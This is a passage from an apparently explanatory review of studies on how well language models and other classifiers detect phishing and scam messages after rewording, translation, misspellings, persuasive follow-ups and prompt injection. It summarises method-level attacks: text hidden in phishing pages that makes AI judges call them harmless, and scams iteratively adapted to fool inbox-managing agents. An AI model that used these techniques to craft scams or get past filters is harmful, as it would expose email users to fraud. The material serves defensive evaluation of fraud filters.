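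Injection did much more damage in *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), which tested models that judge websites from the address, the page's code and a screenshot. The test used imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, with each of 25 texts inserted separately at eight places, which gave 2,000 pages. All four models recognised every page as phishing when no text was inserted. With inserted text and a simple prompt, GPT-5 failed on 39.9% of the pages, Gemma 3 on 64.7%, Grok 4 Fast on 65.1% and Llama 4 Maverick on 84.7%. The most effective texts presented the page as something harmless, such as training material.

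Several differences from the email test could account for the higher rates. A web page has many places where a model reads text that a visitor never sees. Koide and colleagues also counted refusals and unreadable replies as successes for the attacker, because such replies break an automated filter, while Hasan and colleagues dropped replies that they could not interpret. The models had identical scores on pages without inserted text, so a model that filters unaltered pages well can still perform poorly under injection.

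Koide and colleagues then tried a defence that marks page content as untrusted, supplies the brand's genuine web addresses and checks the format of the reply. GPT-5's failure rate dropped to 0.3%, but Llama 4 Maverick's dropped only to 61.7%. On 25 real phishing sites with inserted text, GPT-5 still failed 8.9% of the time with the defence, compared with 52.0% without it. The defence also made Gemma 3 treat anything unfamiliar as suspect, and its false alarm rate on 250 genuine websites rose from 6.5% to 25.2%.

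Translation, the third change in Hasan and colleagues' study, increased false alarms but hardly affected misses. They translated 170 genuine and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 caught all nine phishing emails in every translation, while GPT-4o missed one each in English, Bangla and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% in English to 30.6% in Bangla, 24.7% in Hindi and 17.1% in Chinese. Grok-3's rose from 24.1% to an average of 43.3%, and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%.

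The paper describes translation as an attack, but a scammer would gain nothing from it in these results. The harm falls on people who receive genuine mail in the three languages. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because software translated the emails from English, and a stilted translation may look more suspicious than a message written by a Bangla speaker. Nine phishing emails are also too few to rule out a modest rise in misses.

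The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but the miss rates it reports for altered emails are all 13% or lower. The figures around 40% are Grok-3's false alarm rates on translated mail.

### Rewording that was not meant to evade

To build a varied test set, Toth and colleagues had a language model rewrite 3,300 real emails, both fraudulent and genuine. It wrote six versions of each, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations, while keeping the original purpose. The filters had to sort the resulting 23,100 emails, including the originals, into phishing, spam and valid mail. Because the genuine emails went through the same rewriting, a filter cannot do well by spotting machine-written text.

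The filters were Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. Qwen's accuracy fell on the reworded emails, while Gemini's stayed level or rose by up to two percentage points. The rise may have occurred because the rewriting removed broken characters and leftover web code from the old emails.

Given only the subject and body, Qwen labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid across originals and rewrites, and Gemini labelled 33 as valid. If about a third of the emails were phishing, Qwen missed roughly 15% of the phishing emails and Gemini less than 0.5%. Adding information about the sender, links and attachments reduced the numbers to 882 and 13. Gemini made more errors with genuine mail, labelling 398 valid emails as phishing from the subject and body alone, compared with Qwen's 29. With the additional information, Gemini's figure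 fell to 215.

Gemini's result is the best evidence that a recent model can still detect phishing emails after they are reworded, but the rewording was weak. The versions differed in length and names, and nobody had told the rewriter to remove scam cues or get past a filter. The result shows that Gemini does not depend on the exact wording of known emails, but not how it would handle the kind of rewriting that Afane and colleagues used.

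The study also bears on whether models recognise well-known scams from their training data. Of the 3,300 original emails, 300 came from private inboxes and had never been public. Qwen did markedly worse on these than on the public ones, while Gemini did equally well on both. If the private emails had been harder, Gemini should have done worse on them too. Toth and colleagues conclude that Qwen had probably seen the public emails in training. Part of the drop that other studies measure after rewording may therefore come from losing this advantage, at least for some models.

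Toth and colleagues also checked the emails that a model got wrong in all seven versions, and found that one in the Nazario collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A few mislabeled emails hardly affect the results when a filter misses a fifth of the emails, but they matter more for the rates on original emails, where Gmail missed only 11 of 600.

### Persuasion over several rounds

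A fraudster who gets a hesitant reply can try again with a better story. In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated this by using the language model DeepSeek-R1 to write 2,141 fraudulent messages in English and Chinese, based on 146 real cases. For each message, DeepSeek-R1 also wrote three follow-ups. The first adds credibility, the second urgency and the third emotional appeal.

Unlike a fraud filter, the model is not asked whether the message is a scam. It writes an ordinary reply, either as an assistant advising a user or as the person who received the message. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then classifies the reply as recognising the fraud, falling for it or asking for more details. The next follow-up comes only if the model asks for more details. The model fails if it has not recognised the fraud after four rounds.

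Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of 15 models and recognised 92.6% of the frauds. GPT-4o recognised 75.3% and GLM-3-turbo, from the Chinese company Zhipu, 38.9%. GPT-4o recognised 74% of phishing scams and 77% of fake job offers when acting as an assistant, but only 57% and 1.3% when playing the recipient. In that role, 12 of the 15 models recognised fewer than 7% of the fake job offers.

The job result may partly reflect the role the model was given. A model told to play a job seeker may politely express interest even in an offer it would call fraudulent if asked directly. Operators of fraud filters would not give a model this role, so the result matters less for filters than for software agents that act on a person's behalf.

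A success rate in *Fraud-R1* is not equivalent to recall. The benchmark contains no genuine messages and has no before-and-after comparison. *Fraud-R1* sends no follow-ups once a model recognises the fraud, so only uncertain cases reach the later rounds. The second and third follow-ups add pressure, which filters associate with fraud, while the rewriting in the other experiments removes it.

### Models released in 2026

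Research on fraud filters tends to lag behind model releases. In July 2026, Topcuoglu and colleagues still reported results for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 65%, and a model they call "ChatGPT 4o1", which scored 64%. Apart from Toth and colleagues' test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main evidence on models from 2026 comes from *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), a study of agents that manage an inbox.

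Each agent read an email and chose an action, such as replying, clicking a link or reporting it. Six models first received phishing emails from old public collections and handled all of them safely. Tan and colleagues then generated new phishing emails rather than rewording the old ones. A program repeatedly wrote a batch, measured how the agent responded and kept a change to its own instructions if the next batch did more harm. The drop in performance therefore measures the difference between old scams and scams adapted to one particular filter.

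Each model was tested on phishing emails adapted to it. Qwen3.7-Plus caught none, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.20 each caught 17%, GPT-5.4 caught 45%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught all of them. Each result is based on about a dozen phishing emails, so 17% means two emails. Even so, the difference between the models that caught everything and those that caught almost nothing is too large to be due to chance.

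Tan and colleagues also built one set of adapted emails for use against any model and tested nine other models on it. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 11 phishing emails, but the benchmark counts archiving or ignoring an email as catching it. The published precision implies that GPT-5.6 also archived, ignored or reported eight of the nine genuine emails, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did so with all nine. Archiving a routine message is often reasonable, but GPT-5.6 explicitly reported five of the genuine emails as phishing, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported four. Their 100% recall is therefore weak evidence that they could distinguish phishing from genuine emails. Four models, including the smaller, older GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, caught less than 10% of the phishing emails.

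One follow-up experiment comes close to a controlled test of the keyword explanation. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the phishing emails from the general set, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 67%. When Tan and colleagues changed the framing to stress authority and urgency, both models caught every email. The experiment changed two features at once and used new batches of about a dozen phishing emails, but it suggests that pressure is still a strong scam cue for current models and that emails without it are harder for some of them to catch.

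None of these experiments tested a model from 2026 on the same scams before and after they were rewritten to evade it. The published miss rates for that comparison are for models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

### Miss rates side by side

In the table, "before" refers to the unaltered message unless otherwise noted in the row. Ranges cover several filters or both collections of emails. Rates in different rows come from different emails, prompts and ways of counting, so only the rates within a row are comparable.

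| Study | Filter | Kind of change | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, LLaMA 3.1 8B | Several at once, by GPT-4 | 15–18% | 28–33% |
| Afane and colleagues | Five language models | Cue removal and calmer tone, by GPT-4o | 0.3–4.0% | 4.8–19.0%; with examples 8.3–31.0% |
| Afane and colleagues | Three word-based classifiers | Same | 1.8–7.5% | 11.2–16.3%; with examples 16.0–30.3% |
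| Afane and colleagues | Gmail, Proofpoint, SpamAssassin | Same | 0.3–4.0% | 6.8–12.3%; with examples 6.0–22.5% |
| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Polished wording | 0% | 4.2% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Polished wording | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Grok-3 | Polished wording | 0% | 0% |
| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 4; Grok-3 | Injected notes in polished emails | 4.2%; 12.7%; 0% (polished, no note) | 1.1%; 2.9%; 1.6% |
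| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 4; Grok-3 | Translation into three languages | 1 of 9; 1 of 9; 0 of 9 | 2 of 27; 0 of 27; 0 of 27 |
| Koide and colleagues | GPT-5; Gemma 3; Grok 4 Fast; Llama 4 Maverick | Injected text in phishing websites | 0% | 39.9%; 64.7%; 65.1%; 84.7% |
| Toth and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-72B; Gemini 3.1 Pro | New length and names, no attempt to evade | Not given separately | About 15%; under 0.5% (originals and rewrites together) |
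| Yang and colleagues | 15 models, in open replies | Up to three persuasive follow-ups | No comparison | 7–61% not recognised |
| Tan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5; Gemini 3.5 Flash; GPT-5.4; Grok 4.20; Kimi K2.5; Qwen3.7-Plus | New emails adapted to each model | 0% (old public emails) | 0%; 0%; 55%; 83%; 83%; 100% |

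## Same messages, different rewriting methods and detectors

Hasan's and Afane's groups used different emails, prompts and filters, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their miss rates comes from the rewriting. To isolate that effect, researchers can rewrite the same scams with several methods and test every version on the same detectors. Chen and colleagues ran such a test with 1,600 phishing messages, three rewriting methods and ten detectors.

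### What matching adds

Matching also allows a sharper statistical test. When a detector reads two versions of a message, it can catch both, miss both or catch only one. Messages with the same verdict in both versions say nothing about which method is harder to detect, so McNemar's test ignores them. If the detector catches b messages only in one version and c messages only in the other, the test statistic is

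(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two methods were equally hard to detect, a value above 3.84 would turn up less than 5% of the time.

The test would show whether chance could explain the net gain of about 12 detected scams when Chang and colleagues included rewritten examples in their prompts. A net gain of 12 could come from 12 new catches and no new misses, which gives a statistic of 12, far above the threshold. It could also come from 26 new catches and 14 new misses, which gives 3.6, below the threshold.

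Chen and colleagues used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions, and then compared pairs of methods with McNemar's test. Their sample is also much larger, with 1,600 messages compared with 126. At a recall of 70%, this reduces the margin of error from about 8 points either way to about 2.

### Ten detectors, few of them large language models

Five of the detectors come from academic papers and five from industry or open-source projects. Chen and colleagues ran them as released, with no further training. The paper gives the type of model for the academic detectors but only the names of the industrial ones. Of these, Rspamd is a well-known mail filter that, like SpamAssassin, combines rules and statistical checks.

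The table gives each detector's MCC, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the lowest and highest scores on new phishing messages written by six language models.

| Detector | Kind of detector | Synonym replacement | Free rewriting | New phishing by six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | Small fine-tuned language model (DeBERTa) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| PhishingV3 | Type not given | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
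| ScamLLM | Small fine-tuned language model (RoBERTa or similar) | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Email Agent | Type not given | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| SpamAssassin | Rules and statistical checks | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.36 |
| XGBoost | Decision trees on measures of writing style | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Rspamd | Rules and statistical checks | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| PiMRef | Extracts names and checks them against a knowledge base | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.16 |
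| SpamScanner | Type not given | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| T5-Phishing | Small language model (T5) with a classifier on top | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.15 to 0.41 |

DeBERTa and RoBERTa are based on BERT and are far smaller than a chat model. Developers fine-tune them to return a label instead of writing a reply. The paper that introduced SecureNet compared DeBERTa with large chat models, and the released detector is probably the DeBERTa version. ScamLLM's developers built it to recognise prompts that ask a chatbot for phishing text, so it was a poor fit for this task. Its 0.57 on actual messages is therefore rather surprising.

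Therefore, none of the academic detectors is a language-model fraud filter in the usual sense. The benchmark is good evidence about rewriting methods and about text classifiers in general, but it provides little direct evidence about GPT-5 or Gemini.

### Synonyms and free rewriting

The three rewriting methods come from earlier studies. One mainly replaces words with synonyms, and another follows a fixed list of rewriting rules. In the third, from Afane and colleagues, a language model rewrites the message fairly freely but keeps names and other entities consistent.

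The three best detectors scored much lower on freely rewritten messages than on messages with synonyms replaced. ScamLLM fell from 0.57 to chance, SecureNet lost 0.28 and PhishingV3 lost 0.21. Four other detectors scored higher on the freely rewritten messages. SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42, but the other three were close to chance on both versions, so their small gains mean little.

MCC also depends on how a detector classifies genuine messages, which were not part of the matching. The paired tests are stronger evidence because they compare only the verdicts on the 1,600 phishing messages. These tests showed significant differences between the rewriting methods, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the rewriting procedure because the source messages were the same.

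The comparison covers only rewrites, so it does not show how much each method lowered a detector's score relative to the original messages. SecureNet scored 0.78 on human-written phishing overall, but that figure comes from a broader collection of messages. The 0.04 gap between it and SecureNet's score on synonym-replaced messages therefore does not measure the effect of synonym replacement.

### The cues that missed messages lacked

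Chen and colleagues then looked at which freely rewritten messages SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed. They checked each message for eight features, such as urgent wording, a request to log in, or a request to submit information. For both detectors, three features were rarer in the missed messages than in the caught ones:

| Feature | How much rarer in missed messages |
|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 15.3 to 15.7 percentage points |
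| Login or account requests | 35.8 to 38.2 points |
| Requests to submit information | 31.5 to 38.7 points |

Instructions to visit a particular address or page did not differ significantly between the two groups, and results for requests to click or open something were inconsistent.

A separate model scored each message for persuasion techniques, and its results for SecureNet appear contradictory. Messages that SecureNet missed scored higher on scarcity, the suggestion that something is limited or about to run out. Scarcity and urgency usually go together. The rewritten messages may still have pressured the reader without using the stock phrases, which would explain why the persuasion model detected the pressure and SecureNet did not.

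The pattern fits the keyword explanation that Chang's and Afane's groups proposed, but this part of the analysis is not matched, because the missed messages and the caught messages are different messages. An advance-fee letter that never asked anyone to log in would count as lacking a login request whether or not it had been rewritten, and such letters might be harder for SecureNet to detect for some other reason. Chen and colleagues say that their feature analyses establish associations, not causes.

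The same features were also linked to disagreements between the two detectors. New phishing messages that only SecureNet caught contained urgent wording 23 to 41 percentage points less often than those that both detectors caught. They also contained login requests 17 to 34 points less often and information requests 17 to 28 points less often. These gaps held for each of the five language models that had written enough usable messages for the comparison. Conversational style made no significant difference. PhishingV3 seems to rely on explicit requests more than SecureNet does.

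### Changing only the model that writes the scam

An automated workflow generated the six sets of new phishing messages, changing only the model that wrote them. The messages were not rewrites of existing scams, so the sets are matched by prompt. The choice of writing model significantly affected every detector's detection rate.

The most striking result is for the DeepSeek model. SecureNet caught 7.4% of its messages and XGBoost caught 87.8%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that XGBoost is by far the better filter, but both detectors had an MCC of 0.20 on this set. When half the test messages are genuine, MCC depends only on recall (R) and the false alarm rate (F):

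MCC = (R − F) / √[(R + F)(2 − R − F)]

SecureNet's R was 0.074, so an MCC of 0.20 requires F to be almost zero, which means it flagged almost nothing. For XGBoost, with R at 0.878, the same MCC requires F to be about 0.72, so it would have flagged roughly seven in ten genuine messages as phishing. The calculation assumes an even split of phishing and genuine messages, but if only a fifth were phishing, XGBoost's false alarm rate would still be about 65%. Neither detector would be useful against these messages.

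Some differences between writers are visible in the text. GPT-5.4 told the recipient to go to a particular address or page in 37% of its messages, and Gemini did so in 84%. The share of messages asking the recipient to click or open something ranged from 23% to 60% across writers. A detector that responds to such instructions will do better against some writers than others, though the writers differed on all eight features at once.

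This is a problem for most tests of rewritten scams, including those of Chang, Afane and Hasan, where a single OpenAI model did all the rewriting. Results from one model can be misleading. PhishingV3, for example, scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on the messages of five models but 0.05 on DeepSeek's.

Chen and colleagues also compared human-written with AI-written phishing, and nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on the AI-written sets. They warn that this comparison does not isolate the effect of AI authorship, because the messages came from different public datasets. The persuasion scores offer a partial explanation for the drop. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than genuine mail on every reported combination of persuasion techniques. In AI-written text the gap nearly disappeared, because the genuine messages were also more persuasive. On one measure, which captures friendliness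 and flattery, the median score was higher in AI-written text by 0.70 for phishing and 0.81 for genuine mail. A filter that uses a warm, persuasive tone as a sign of phishing will therefore have trouble with mail written with a chatbot's help.

### Phone scams and word counts

Word-count classifiers fail in similar ways. *Talking Like a Phisher* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on transcripts of 609 real Korean telephone scams and 609 everyday conversations. Each classifier learned from TF-IDF word weights. GPT-4o then reworded all 609 scam calls and inserted friendly, harmless talk among the fraudulent parts.

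Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 81.3%. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, dropped the most, by 30.96 points to 64.5%. Random forest, another method based on decision trees, lost only 2.9 points and recognised 95.9% of the rewritten calls.

The percentages before and after rewriting measure slightly different things. The earlier ones match a mixed test set of 244 scam and ordinary transcripts, which makes them accuracy, while the later ones match the 609 rewritten scams alone, which makes them recall. Gradient boosting's original figure corresponds to 11 errors out of 244. If about half of the 244 were scams and all 11 errors were missed scams, its recall before rewriting was still about 91%, and the real drop was at least 26 points. That is somewhat smaller than the headline drop but still large.

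Only about a fifth of the transcripts were held back for testing, so most of the 609 rewritten calls were new versions of calls that the classifiers had already seen in training or tuning. This overlap probably also makes the classifiers look more robust than they are.

Harmless talk works against a word-count classifier because it lowers the scaled value of each scam word. Software usually scales the list of word values for each text to a fixed length, so that long texts do not get higher scores merely for being long. Suppose a transcript contains only four scam words of equal value. After scaling, each has a value of 0.5, and if each carries a weight of 1, the total is 2. If the speaker adds twelve neutral words with a weight of zero, each scam word's value shrinks to 0.25 and the total falls to 1, although all four scam words are still there. The effect may be stronger in the Korean data,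 because the genuine class consisted of everyday conversation, which the added small talk resembles.

In a smaller trial, Li and colleagues compared four rewriters, and the drop in accuracy again depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Average accuracy fell by 3.4 points with GPT-4o mini, 7.2 with Gemini 2.0, 16.2 with GPT-4o and 33.8 with Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 lowered accuracy the most partly because it often went off topic, so some of its transcripts were hardly scam calls any more. The paper reports 100 transcripts, but the percentages only fit 146, though the order of the rewriters is the same with either number.

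None of the genuine conversations were rewritten, and the test on rewritten calls included no genuine ones. The results therefore do not show how many ordinary calls the more robust classifiers would flag.

### Misspelled words and a text-cleaning defence

A scammer can also keep the same sentences and change letters inside words, for example by swapping two letters or replacing an "o" with a zero. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested four automated attacks of this kind on five trained classifiers. In the main tests, the classifiers represented each word by a list of 100 numbers learned from how the word is used, and each email by the average of its words' lists. They ignored any word not in their vocabulary, so a misspelling that a human reader would hardly notice can remove a suspicious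 word from the calculation.

The attack software had full access to the classifier. It changed an email in small steps and kept the changes that lowered the phishing score most. Most of the other studies assume a much weaker attacker, a scammer who cannot see inside the classifier.

The defence cleans the text before classification. A spelling corrector repairs words up to two letters away from a known word, and a second program splits words that have been run together. Kulal and colleagues report how many of the successfully altered emails the classifier caught after cleaning. Adding the emails that resisted the attack gives an estimate of recall over all 498 phishing emails in the test, assuming the classifier still catches the resistant emails after cleaning. The table shows this estimate for two classifiers and two of the attacks.

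| Classifier and attack | No attack | Attack, no cleaning | Attack, then cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, DeepWordBug | 89% | 2% | 84% |
| Logistic regression, TextBugger | 89% | 6% | 52% |
| Neural network, DeepWordBug | 87% | 5% | 78% |
| Neural network, TextBugger | 87% | 5% | 57% |

Cleaning undid most of the damage from DeepWordBug, but only about half of the damage from TextBugger. One likely reason is that TextBugger changed more words. Against logistic regression, it altered 57% of the words in an average email, while DeepWordBug altered 22%.

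The software searched for changes that fooled the classifier, and the cleaning step came afterwards. An attacker who could run trial emails through the whole system would do better, because they would keep only the misspellings that the corrector cannot repair.

The defence also increases false alarms on ordinary mail. In the test on later emails that stood in for real deployment, training and testing the neural network on cleaned text raised its recall from 90% to 93%, but also raised its false alarm rate from about 3.6% to 5.5%, calculated from the published precision. With this way of representing words, the additional cleaning improved F1 only for the support vector machine. F1 fell for the neural network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and barely changed for random forest, although the paper states that the cleaning consistently improved the classifiers.

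Kulal and colleagues also tested 88 phishing emails that ChatGPT and Llama had written from scratch. With cleaning, the neural network caught all of them. These emails were not written to evade a filter, and the researchers had selected them from about 300, keeping only those that looked like convincing phishing. The result supports the distinction between AI-written and rewritten scams, because it shows that text from a language model is not necessarily harder to classify.

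### Large models against trained classifiers

Large language models are hard to compare directly with trained classifiers. Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* that language models were less accurate than conventional classifiers. They tested compressed open models that can run on a single computer, and did not fine-tune them. Accuracy ranged from 49% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 81% for the largest, which had 32 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering reached 79%, compared with 55% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

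The labels in that test favoured the trained classifiers. The emails came from collections that separate spam from legitimate mail, but the prompt asked the models whether an email was a phishing or scam attempt. A model that correctly answered "no" to an unwanted advertisement was therefore marked wrong. The conventional classifiers avoided this problem because they learned from the same labels. The paper also discusses losses on reworded emails, but those figures appear to restate earlier published results, so they should not count as a second measurement.

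The fairest comparison on reworded messages is still Afane and colleagues' test, in which most of the language models handled the hardest rewrites better than the word-based classifiers did. Toth and colleagues conclude from it that robust detection will increasingly depend on advanced models, from small fine-tuned ones such as BERT to large reasoning models. Chen and colleagues' results give little support to this conclusion for the small fine-tuned models, because free rewriting badly reduced the performance of SecureNet and ScamLLM, which are both of that kind.

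### Failures that all classifiers share, and those of large models

Rewording scam messages lowers detection in every family of text classifier that researchers have tested, including word-count models, small fine-tuned models, commercial mail filters and large chat models, so the weakness is not specific to language models. Detection falls because any classifier learns from examples in which certain wording goes with fraud, and a rewriter can change that wording. The size of the drop depends on the detector, the rewriting method and the model that does the rewriting, as the results for ScamLLM and PhishingV3 show.

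Misspellings probably mostly harm classifiers with a fixed vocabulary. A large model splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces and can often infer the intended word from context, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss. But Kulal and colleagues did not test a large model on their altered emails, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

Prompt injection is a problem for models that follow instructions, such as the chat models that Koide and colleagues tested on phishing websites. Small fine-tuned models such as SecureNet are largely safe from it because they have no instructions for an attacker to replace and output only a label.

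Large models also sometimes fail to give a verdict, whereas a trained classifier always returns a score, even if it is wrong. Thapa and colleagues counted unreadable replies separately. When they treated these as errors, accuracy fell by 4 points for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and by 10 points for the largest Qwen model.

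## Whether a rewritten scam is still a scam

When these studies calculate miss rates, they count a rewritten message as a scam because the original was one. But the rewriting may have removed whatever made the original recognisable as fraud. If it did, a model that answers "not a scam" may have judged the text correctly, and some of the counted misses would be labelling errors.

### The internship advert

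Chang and colleagues show a recruitment scam before and after GPT-4 rewrote it. The original vaguely offers jobs to foreign applicants. It is signed in the name of a recruiter at the oil company Chevron but asks applicants to send their CVs to an address at job4u.com. This mismatch is the best evidence of fraud in the text. The rewritten version advertises a ten-week paid internship for software engineers and asks applicants to reply with a CV. It keeps the recruiter's name but omits Chevron and the address.

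GPT-4 was instructed to avoid unusual demands, but the original did not demand payment, so it had no demand to remove. The new text reads like many genuine internship adverts, and a careful person who saw nothing else would have little reason to call it fraud. The genuine recruitment message printed beside it is a poor comparison because it is a short note asking a colleague to confirm a meeting, so a filter could tell the two apart by topic.

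Other rewrites keep more evidence of fraud. In the loan offer from the same paper, the lender still uses a free webmail address and claims to be in New York, but gives a WhatsApp number without a New York code. A model that accepts this offer as legitimate has overlooked evidence in the text, but one that accepts the internship advert may not have. The published miss rates count both as the same kind of error.

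It would not take many messages like the internship advert to produce the whole drop in recall. GPT-3.5 caught 82% of the original scams and 67% of the rewrites, and its accuracy and precision imply a false alarm rate of roughly 10%. Suppose that a share q of the rewrites looked exactly like genuine messages, so that GPT-3.5 flagged only 10% of them, and that it caught the other rewrites as often as it caught originals. Then

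0.67 = 0.82 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q

which gives q ≈ 0.21, or about 26 of the 126 messages. If one rewrite in five had lost every sign of fraud, the fall in recall would need no other explanation. Chang and colleagues do not report how many had.

### What the label records

The usual reply is that fraud is something the sender does. A fake recruiter who plans to charge an applicant for a visa next week starts the fraud with the first polite message, and the applicant loses the money however that message is worded. A filter exists to protect the applicant, so the sender's intention is a sensible standard.

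Some large frauds begin with harmless text. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which scammers build a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, and senior staff handled the payment stage. A filter applied only to the chats of that 87% would process mostly friendly conversation, even though all of it was part of a fraud.

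The reply is stronger for messages that scammers sent than for messages produced in an experiment. Nobody sent the internship advert to a victim, so its label can't reflect a sender's intention. The advert is labelled a scam because GPT-4 rewrote it from a scam message, and that label is justified only if a scammer could use the new text for the same fraud. That seems likely here, because a CV gives the scammer personal details and a person to write to, but it needs checking for other rewrites.

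The right standard depends on what the miss rate is meant to measure. Labels should follow the sender's intention if the goal is to estimate how many harmful messages reach people, but a test of whether a model misses scams because of their wording should leave out messages that contain no evidence of fraud. Chang and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on keywords, which is a claim about wording, but they support it with labels based on the original sender's intention.

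### A limit for any filter that sees only the text

The objection can be made exact. Treat scam texts and genuine texts as two probability distributions, P and G, over all possible messages. A filter that sees only the text amounts to a set A of texts that it flags. Its recall is P(A), the probability that a scam is in the set, and its false alarm rate is G(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any set can produce:

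d = max over all A of |P(A) − G(A)|

The distance is 0 when scammers and genuine senders use every text equally often, and 1 when no text comes from both. No filter's recall can exceed its false alarm rate by more than d, so

miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − d

If the distance is 0.6 and the false alarm rate is 5%, the filter misses at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.35, or 35%, of the scams, however good its model is.

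*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this inequality, which follows from Le Cam's lemma, to telling AI-written text from human text. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to scams.

To see how rewriting affects the distance, suppose there are only four kinds of message, and a filter can identify a message's kind but nothing else about it.

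| Kind of message | Genuine messages | Original scams | Rewritten scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for a password or fee | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| Job or loan offer with a mismatched address | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary job or loan offer | 45% | 15% | 45% |
| Friendly conversation | 45% | 15% | 15% |

The first two kinds are more common among the original scams than among genuine messages, by 45 and 15 points, so the distance is 0.6. A filter that flags both kinds catches 70% of the scams and wrongly flags 10% of genuine messages. Its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 40%, the lowest total any filter can achieve. Rewriting then turns three scams in ten into ordinary offers, and the distance falls to 0.3. The same filter now catches 40% of the scams, and its error rates add up to 70%, again the lowest possible total.

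The inequality gives a lower bound on the share of original scams the filter misses, and the true minimum can be higher. In this example, the filter would have to stop flagging the second kind of message to keep false alarms at 5%. It would then miss 50% of the original scams, well above the lower bound of 35%.

The same limit would apply even to a perfect model, which would know exactly how often scammers and genuine senders use each text. After rewriting, ordinary job and loan offers are as common among the scams as among genuine messages. If one message in 100 is a scam, an offer of this kind has a 1% chance of being one. The perfect model would answer "not a scam", be right 99 times out of 100, and let through every scam of this kind. Better prompts, more training or a larger model can bring a filter closer to this limit, but getting past it takes evidence from outside the message, such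 as data about the sender or more messages from the same person.

Chakraborty and colleagues work out how much more messages help. If a detector sees n messages, each drawn independently from the same source, the distance between the two possible sources becomes

dₙ = 1 − exp(−n × I + o(n))

where I is a measure of how much the distributions differ, and o(n) stands for terms that matter less and less as n grows. As long as the distributions differ at all, the distance approaches 1. Their example is a social media account with many posts, but a scam conversation fits the assumptions less well. Its messages are not independent, and the scammer can keep everything ordinary until the victim has moved to another app. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they encouraged promising targets to switch to encrypted apps for this reason, among others.

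The limit also shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many scams. The AUROC, which many detection papers report, is the probability that a detector rates a random positive case as more suspicious than a random negative one. For a given distance d, the AUROC can be at most 1/2 + d − d²/2, which is 0.92 when d is 0.6. At that distance, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 misses at least 35% of scams if only 5% of genuine messages may trigger an alarm.

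An attacker can reduce the distance on purpose. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) contains a related bound and a warning that an adversary can use an advanced language model to imitate human text and evade detection. A scammer who imitates genuine mail must also get the victim to do something that benefits the scammer at some point, so imitation is easy for an opening message and harder for a payment request.

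Published results can put a lower bound on the distance d for a particular test, since no filter's recall can exceed its false alarm rate by more than d. In Afane and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed 11.8% of the harder rewrites of the Nazario emails, and no language model wrongly flagged more than 5.3% of genuine mail. Apart from sampling error, the distance was therefore at least 0.83, so the lowest possible sum of the miss and false alarm rates was at most 17%. If the genuine mail had been account notices instead of newsletters and discussions, the distance would be smaller and that minimum higher.

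### Checking that the meaning survived

Whether a rewritten message should still be labeled a scam depends on how much of the fraud remains, and the studies check this in different ways or not at all. Chang and colleagues state that their rewrites preserved the original meaning but describe no check. Afane and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to keep the original request, but their methods section describes no test of whether it did. In the example they print, an email that threatens to block an account within 24 hours becomes a polite notice about an upgrade, but both versions ask the reader to click a link.

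They also told GPT-4o not to mention sums of money, and this may have damaged some of the frauds, because such sums are the bait in many of the Nigerian Fraud emails. Without the sum, an email may still ask for personal details, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to send them.

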